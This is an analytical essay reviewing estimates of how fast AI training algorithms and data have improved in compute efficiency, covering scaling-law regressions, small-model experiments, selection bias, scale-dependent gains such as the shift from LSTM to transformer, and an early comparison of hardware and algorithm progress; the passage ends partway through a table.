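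The main estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025) is a simple example. Let *Y* be a model's capability score, which they calculated from 38 benchmarks, and *F* its training compute. They assumed that

$$Y = k \ln F + b$$

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of a model's methods and data. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Estimate *k* from models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
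2. Subtract *k* ln *F* from each model's score, which leaves *b*.
3. Measure how quickly *b* rises among the most capable models. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert that rise into compute. The yearly gain is *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about sixfold.

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on *k*, because the less compute raises a model's score, the more of the improvement must have come from better methods. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 models alone gives a gain of about 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues got 2.7-fold when they estimated *k* from all the models for which they had compute figures, and about 20-fold when they fitted the effects of compute and time together in a single regression.

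Two older studies built time into a full scaling law. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, used about a hundred image-recognition models and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Their 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then fitted about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to an equation of this form:

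$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-\alpha' t} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\beta}}e^{-\beta' t}$$

*L* is the model's loss, *N* its number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data and *t* the year of publication. The other letters are constants. The exponential terms make a newer model perform as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Data efficiency, for example, grows at the rate *β′*/*β*.

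The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The paper's original version gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes less than a 100-fold gain in small models to known improvements.

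### Experiments with small models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing training runs under controlled conditions. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, nearly meets those conditions. Competitors race to train a small copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They all use the same data and nearly the same model size, and they document every record in full.

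*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) put the total gain at roughly 30-fold. Because the starting recipe imitated GPT-2, Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years since 2019, which gives 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Faster code and better use of the chips added only about 1.1-fold.

The contest may exaggerate progress. Competitors tune their methods to one small model, and the contest's founder doubts that all of those methods would work in larger models. The contest also leaves out some kinds of progress, such as better data, post-training and improvements that only help large models.

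In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) varied both the training recipe and the data. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Updating both the recipe and the data raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total.

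In February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho reviewed most of the available estimates and guessed that efficiency was growing about tenfold a year, counting all training compute. Ho gave an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold a year and warned that the guess might change from day to day. A simple comparison supports growth of at least several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculated a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that and similar models.

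The table converts doubling times into yearly gains.

| Estimate | Period | Domain | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | up to 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining of language models | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× (90%) |
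| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | Language models on many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier language models | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%) around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI's Ho | judgement in 2026 | Language models, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Small language models, fixed data and size | 1.6× | none given |
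| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small language models, with better data | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

Whether efficiency has kept up with compute depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows 29% as fast as compute if it rises 1.6-fold a year, 68% as fast if it rises threefold, and 43% faster if it rises tenfold.

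### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between Gundlach's figure and the larger ones exists because the studies hold different things fixed. If Gundlach adds a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it, the speedrun estimate rises from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, which is fairly close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining.

Cost figures can make algorithmic progress look faster because they also reflect cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. He suggested that this 600-fold fall might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from running the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The split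 is a guess. Only the last two factors reduce the number of operations, and together they come to 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

Post-training probably explains part of the difference between older and newer estimates. The 2024 study covered only pretraining and ended in 2023, before reasoning models. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Ho cites, put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions. But outsiders rarely know how much compute developers use for post-training. If newer models use a lot of compute that the estimates leave out, they will look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use more inference compute to answer each question, so some of the compute they appear to save in training is used at inference instead.

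Scher's estimate is high partly because it measures how fast companies catch up with existing models. A company that is catching up can distil the existing model, knows that the goal is possible, and may know how others reached it. This rate is the right one for predicting when smaller companies will reach today's capabilities, but it probably overstates how much the leading developers gain from better methods.

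The rate of efficiency gains is harder to measure at the frontier, because developers have little reason to train a very large model with outdated methods for comparison. Researchers therefore extrapolate from smaller models.

With their main method, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year without models known to be distilled and about fivefold with them. Including distilled models therefore made little difference, although distillation should make catching up look faster. This is only weak evidence against distillation as an explanation, because developers often don't say whether they distilled a model.

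Missing data on compute can bias the estimates in either direction. If a developer secretly reached some level of capability with little compute, outsiders start their trend line from a later, less efficient model and overestimate progress. If the most efficient recent models are secret, outsiders underestimate progress.

Developers may also tune newer models to the tests. Ho and colleagues found that models scored higher on benchmarks that leading labs report than on benchmarks the labs ignore, but the difference equaled two or three months of progress and was not statistically significant. Such tuning is therefore unlikely to explain a sixfold yearly gain, although it could still matter at individual capability levels.

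### Do labs with more compute also have better methods?

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a deeper problem with the residual method. The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods in any given year, but some labs have better methods than others, and a lab chooses how much compute to use partly based on how good its methods are.

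Whitfill simplifies the scaling law so that only data matters. In logarithms, it becomes

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln D - \beta' t$$

If labs with better methods also train on more data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons. The equation has no term for differences between labs, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. This makes *β* too large and the estimated rate of progress, *β′*/*β*, too small. If labs with better methods use less data, the estimate is too high instead.

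Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study, with the true growth rate set at 45% a year. The fitted growth rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a lab's methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues (2024) overestimated the growth rate. They estimated *β* at only about 0.04, while experiments that keep the methods the same give about 0.37. If selection explained the whole difference, they would have overstated the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of nine, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to the ninth root of three, or about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues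 attribute the low *β* to the scale of the models in their data.

Both kinds of correlation are plausible. A well-funded company can often afford better researchers and data engineers as well as more chips, in which case the usual estimates are too low. But a lab with excellent methods may beat its rivals with little data or compute.

The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on the demand claim. Better methods lead a developer to use more compute only if the developer's rebound is above 100%. Researchers can't fully correct their estimates of algorithmic progress without knowing how developers respond to it. Whitfill suggests using training experiments, or cases in which a lab's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

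### How much of the gain is better data?

Large estimates of algorithmic progress are hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to attribute such a gain to algorithms, because both models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and DeepSeek-V3's changes to that design seem too modest.

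The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement comes from training data. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba gave Qwen3 large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resembled the tasks people would test it on. Millidge also points to AI labs' spending on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

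Millidge's case rests mainly on experience in the field. Companies might pay billions for data that improves their best models without saving much compute. As a better test, Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

Patel and Han did this at small scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The older dataset, OpenWebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer one, UltraFineWeb, contained text selected from a much larger web crawl by a classifier trained to pick out useful text.

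The combined gain from data and methods was only about 15-fold, whereas their separate gains would multiply to about 44-fold if they were fully independent. So better data may add much less than 12-fold once the methods are up to date, although noise in the tests could explain some of the shortfall. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The experiment supports Millidge's ranking of data above methods, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of each one's share of the gain.

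Results from such small runs may not apply to leading models, which take about ten million times as much compute. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered data, while large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text. New methods may also matter more at scale. Patel and Han think researchers' main achievement was to make very large training runs possible at all, for example by keeping them stable, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that.

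Gundlach is more sceptical about data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on one test with about a third to a tenth of the original training text, depending on the model's size. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably hadn't chosen the best balance between model size and data. Gundlach thinks better text alone gave a two- to fourfold gain, and that knowing how to use it accounts for much of the rest. The test may also favour the educational web pages that Karpathy used.

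Under the data explanation, the link between measured efficiency and compute depends on how companies improve their data. They can pay experts to improve it, which takes little compute. If they use synthetic data instead, part of the measured gain may come from compute used outside the training run. Some of the gains may also run out. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much.

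### Steady growth or occasional jumps?

Most of these methods assume that progress is a smooth exponential, so the yearly rates they produce don't show that it was. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested for a single change of pace by allowing different rates before and after the start of a given year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress seemed much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other dates made little difference. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they could easily have missed a moderate one. Equations in which new methods changed the slope of the scaling law predicted the data nearly as well as their preferred equation.

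The best reason to expect steady growth in algorithmic efficiency is that developers make many small improvements, and differences in luck tend to average out when these gains multiply together. Amodei described most compute multipliers as about 1.2x, and most records in the NanoGPT speedrun beat the previous one by a modest factor.

Large gains can still dominate the total. Suppose a lab finds five 1.2-fold gains and one twofold gain every year, which makes it about five times as efficient, and every fifth year it also finds a tenfold gain. Its efficiency grows fivefold in four years out of five and fiftyfold in the fifth, an average of about eightfold a year. An estimate based on only two years would be either fivefold or nearly sixteenfold a year, depending on whether those years included the tenfold gain. The data behind the recent high estimates cover less than three years and include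 the arrival of reasoning models.

Historical evidence gives some support to this picture. Gundlach summarises experiments with small models in which efficiency rose about 155-fold from 2012 to 2023, but only 2.85-fold after 2019. That is about 1.8-fold a year before 2019, a period that included the adoption of the transformer, and 1.3-fold a year afterwards. The speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain for the later period, so the experiments probably missed some improvements. Byrnes similarly guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

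On some tests, newer public methods have done worse than older ones. In Patel and Han's largest runs, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a model from 2022, did worse than GPT-2's, and a dataset called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. They suspect the GPT-NeoX result is noise. They think the Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers did little to help with their mostly multiple-choice tests, and that its size would be an advantage in larger runs.

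The evidence supports an average gain of at least 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, and probably a good deal more for leading models. It does not support a steady gain from year to year. Either a tenfold improvement or only small ones from a developer next year would fit the historical pattern.

### The speed-up since 2024

The clearest recent change is in capability, which reflects both compute and efficiency. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

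This result is based on only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens over time. The date of the change is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, but their procedure also found a speed-up in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Better evidence comes from the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Epoch AI found a speed-up of about 40% in this measure in October 2024.

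Later scores fit the faster trend. The best model in April 2024 scored about 127. At the old rate, the best score would have reached about 148 by September 2026, which is about the level of the best models of mid-2025. At the new rate, it would have reached about 165. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index that month with 166.

When the growth rate of capability doubles, the implied yearly gain in efficiency much more than doubles. Ho and colleagues' capability scores rose by 0.352 a year before the change and 0.689 a year after it. With their average *k* of 0.168, these rates imply that effective compute grew about 8-fold a year before the change and 60-fold a year after it. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the efficiency gain rose from about 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year. With the *k* from Llama 2, it rose from about 1.2-fold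 to 6-fold a year.

This rough calculation could reconcile the older, lower estimates with the newer, higher ones, because they would describe different periods. But it counts the benefit of longer reasoning as training efficiency, even though longer reasoning uses more inference compute. If training compute grew more slowly after 2024, better methods and data must have contributed even more.

The speed-up makes it risky to extend any single efficiency trend. A threefold yearly gain, measured mostly on models from before 2024, may be too low now. Projecting a tenfold yearly gain means assuming that developers will keep progressing at the same pace with reinforcement learning and new kinds of data. Compounded over three years, Ho's 80% interval for the yearly rate gives a total gain of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

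Forecasters can avoid most of this uncertainty by extrapolating the trend in the capability index, which requires no estimate of efficiency. But if growth in compute slows, they have to work out how much of the trend came from compute, and the range of estimates for *k* shows that no one can do that well yet.

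## Do the gains from better algorithms grow with the compute behind them?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out scale dependence. If the most important improvements are scale-dependent, some of the measured progress comes from using existing methods in larger models, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. The supply claim would then be partly true even if extra compute never led to new ideas.

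### Parallel and diverging lines

Imagine a plot with training compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, after subtracting the minimum loss that no model can go below. If both axes are logarithmic, the scaling law for one training method is roughly a straight line that slopes downwards:

$$L - L_{\min} = aF^{-\alpha}$$

*F* is training compute, *a* determines the height of the line and *α* determines how steeply it falls. A better method reaches the same loss with less compute, so its line is further to the left. The horizontal distance between two methods' lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

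If both methods have the same *α*, their lines are parallel and the gain is constant. A method that needs a third of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP also needs a third at 10²⁴. If the new method has a larger exponent, *α′*, its line falls more steeply and the lines diverge. The gain then grows with the compute that the old method uses:

$$\text{gain} \propto F^{1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

If *α* is 0.05 and *α′* is 0.1, the gain grows with the square root of compute, so a threefold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP becomes 30-fold at 10²⁰ and 3,000-fold at 10²⁴. Someone who tested the method only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find that it made training less efficient.

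Gains from better algorithms can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering data helped less as compute grew, until it was better not to filter.

### Small models show only small gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for gains that depend on scale. They wanted to explain the roughly 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies.

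The researchers began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an alternative and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made less than a 5% difference.

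The changes improved efficiency less together than their separate gains suggested. When the researchers reverted four components at once to imitate a transformer from around 2017, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the factor of 3.55 expected from the separate gains.

They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. If the individual gains had multiplied together, the transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

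Components from the same period may work well together, so replacing one of them does more damage than replacing the whole set. The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to many training runs, but individual runs gave 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach's group could explain only about a 76-fold gain in small models, even after adding generous estimates from other studies for changes it did not test, including better data. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

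### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a line to the best results.

| Design | Exponent *α* |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformer lines are almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale the researchers tested. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at the harder target of 4.4. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

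*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that size and data should grow about equally.

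Gundlach's group calculated the gain from this change instead of testing it directly. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers followed each recommendation, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

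The researchers extended both results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute that the trend in notable models had reached by 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
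| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The researchers attribute the gap to possible errors in the exponents, better data and innovations they left out.

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave a total of 6,930-fold, and several discussions quote older numbers. Epoch AI's Ho mentions a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Forethought gives 21,400-fold at the frontier, compared with 155-fold for someone who never used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. These older figures differ partly because they extend the fitted lines to the larger training runs of 2025. The size of the revisions also shows how sensitive the total is to small changes in those lines.

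In all versions, large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. The researchers estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they would expect from hardware.

### Progress depends on the reference

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the analyst compares against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern transformers that use the same algorithm and differ only in compute, which grows exponentially. They have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. The researchers assume this makes them twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

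The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. They are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so their growth rate by that measure is zero.

For example, the fitted lines imply that if a developer trains the same transformer design with ten times as much compute, an LSTM would need about 24 times as much compute as before to match its performance. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference would attribute a factor of 10 to compute and 2.4 to better algorithms, even though the developer's algorithm has not changed.

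Steven Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In it, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make their models larger until 2025, which increases the transformer's advantage over the LSTM tenfold. Byrnes argues that the 2024 study's method would record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year.

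One commenter on the essay doubted that the method would make this mistake, because the 2024 study includes many models from after 2018, with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. This is right in principle, but the commenter conceded that compute rises so closely with time in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho, the study's first author, also accepts that such statistical estimates tend to assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale.

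The choice of reference makes little difference to a forecast if compute keeps growing at its old rate, because each tenfold increase in compute still brings the extra 2.4-fold gain. It matters a lot if compute stops growing, because a forecaster who treats that gain as a trend over time would then predict improvements that the existing algorithm cannot deliver.

Steady growth in compute could also make algorithmic progress look smoother than it is. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so one switch to a design whose advantage grows with compute would produce steady gains for years. Gundlach's group therefore suspects that researchers find new ideas less regularly than the measured trend suggests.

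### Another test with small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about as much at low compute as at high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute.

They first estimated gains from published results. They put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, based on the compute that the original transformer and competing models needed for translation in 2017. They estimated 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. They classified all three as compute-dependent. They estimated much smaller gains for the compute-independent advances, at about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation (an early form of the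 normalisation step) and rotary encoding (a way of representing word order).

Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, concluded in an essay for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) does not show the calculation. On a logarithmic scale, the published estimates imply a share of 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach's group found.

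The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Most of the published comparisons measured a gain at only one scale, so they show that the transformer was a large improvement but not that the improvement grew with compute. The upper estimate for mixture-of-experts models comes from comparing the training time of DeepSeek-V3 with that of Meta's Llama 3.1, but those models also differed in many other ways. Multiplying separate gains also ignores the overlap between them that Gundlach's group found.

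Sanderson and colleagues then ran their own experiments with nanoGPT, a simple program for training small copies of GPT-2. They added one method at a time to a model with about 50 million parameters and another with about 110 million. Besides the methods above, they tested FlashAttention, which runs the same calculation faster on a chip, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

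| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two methods did less harm in the larger model, as the researchers expected of compute-dependent advances. But neither produced a gain, and the models differed only about twofold in size. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half instead of staying constant.

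Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. At the larger size, the paper lists a lower loss for both multi-query and sparse attention than for the unmodified model, so by its own definition their gains there should be at least 1. The three compute-independent methods together reduced the loss by 0.26 in the larger model and 0.14 in the smaller one, even though their measured gain was lower in the larger model. The researchers also stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full-sized nanoGPT model needs about 600,000. The experiments show that a method's gain can change with scale, but they are too small and noisy to show how the gain behaves in large models.

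### What if algorithms could help only up to the available compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme model to explain why scale dependence matters. In the usual model, an AI system's capability *C* is the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

$$C = A \times T$$

In the extreme model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

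$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

The term min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of *A* and *T*. The table compares the two models, in arbitrary units.

| Compute *T* | Algorithms *A* | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability in both models. Raising *A* further to 100 adds nothing in the extreme model, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If *T* then doubles to 20, capability in that model quadruples.

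In that last change, the developer only bought more compute, since it already had the algorithms. But an outsider who estimated efficiency by dividing capability by compute would get 10 before the change and 20 after it, so better algorithms and more compute would each appear to have contributed a factor of two.

The extreme model matters for forecasts of AI systems that improve AI because it limits capability to *T*² if compute stays fixed, however much the algorithms improve. The paper's main calculation avoids this limit by assuming that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability as much as 1% more compute. In the extreme model, once *A* exceeds *T*, 1% more compute raises capability by about 2% and better algorithms have no effect. Experiments that measure the benefit of compute would then be a poor guide to the benefit of algorithms.

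The measured gains depend much less on compute than they could in the extreme model. According to the fitted lines, ten times as much compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4-fold, whereas in the extreme model it could raise measured efficiency tenfold. Several improvements also helped at every scale Gundlach's group tested. The paper offers another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing.

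### How strong is the evidence?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the work by Gundlach's group as conclusive evidence against the usual model. That seems too strong, because the largest gains are extrapolated from lines fitted to tiny models. The experiments went up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level.

Even the 29-fold gap at the harder target seems to involve some extrapolation. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss, but training the largest LSTM in the experiment took only about 10¹⁷, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

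Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain at 2023 compute. Gundlach's group tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their importance is better supported than any particular total.

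The extrapolation can be roughly checked partway along, at the compute levels of 2017, where the lines imply that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. That is higher than the 20- to 50-fold range that Sanderson and colleagues took from the translation results, and close to the 60-fold gain in the 2024 study. The estimates measure different things, but they make it less likely that the transformer's advantage disappears just beyond the range of the experiments.

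A weak LSTM baseline could also exaggerate the gap. To avoid this, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, found that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones, and removed dropout, a standard technique, after it made the results worse. But they left out later versions of the LSTM and acknowledge that more tuning might improve how the LSTM scales. In another comparison, researchers long thought that an older optimiser was much worse than its successor for transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

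Poor tuning would make the gap grow with scale only if it hurt large LSTMs more than small ones. That is possible here because the largest LSTMs were 384 units wide, and the researchers set their learning rates by extending a curve fitted to short trials on networks up to 256 units wide. One earlier study found that transformers also have a steeper scaling law than LSTMs in speech modelling, while others found that a model's design made little difference to the slope.

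The experiments also omit much of modern AI development. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's group had not tested. One of the researchers replied that their paper covers only progress up to 2023. Some omissions could make scale dependence look less important than it is. Forethought cites studies that estimate a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both estimated gains grow with compute, whereas Gundlach's group assumed a constant twofold gain. If the 7-fold estimate is right, the group's total efficiency gain rises to nearly 12,000-fold, and almost all of it depends on scale.

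Counting better data could instead lower the share of the gains that depends on scale. Gundlach's group left data out of its total because the published estimates were too uncertain. If the 12-fold gain from newer data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* applied in full at every scale, adding it to the total would reduce that share from 88% to about 68%. The share would fall by less if the gain shrinks in larger models, as Patel and Han suspect.

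Recent progress is harder to explain by growth in training compute. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's o1 also improved greatly on GPT-4o, probably with little extra training compute. A method whose benefit grows with compute cannot produce such gains when compute barely changes.

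However, a new method may not work at all without a large model. Reinforcement learning, for example, teaches a model very little if the model almost never solves the problems it is given. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Epoch AI's Ho similarly thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

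If so, developers first had to increase compute to make the method useful, but could then make rapid progress for a while without adding much more. In the extreme model, this happens when *A* is below *T*. Compute is then ahead of the algorithms, so better algorithms raise capability until they catch up.

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably helps larger models more, but no one has published a curve relating the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning to training compute. Such a curve would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that each affect the result, and because much of its value may lie in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed test.

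## Does more compute lead researchers to better algorithms?

Existing methods can become more efficient as compute grows, even without new ideas. The supply claim would be much stronger if extra compute also helped researchers find better methods. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that it does, after noticing that hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates in several very different fields.

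### A coincidence between hardware and algorithms

Over four decades, the price of computer hardware had fallen about a millionfold, halving roughly every two years. Algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast, give or take a factor of two. Hanson found this strange because huge companies design chips in closely coordinated projects, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly for their own special problems.

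The figures came from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Hanson had discussed one of its findings before the report came out, according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*.

| Field | Progress | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold) | 5–15% a year in competitions | All of it, since the hardware was fixed |
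| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | Roughly half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | Roughly half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | Roughly half |
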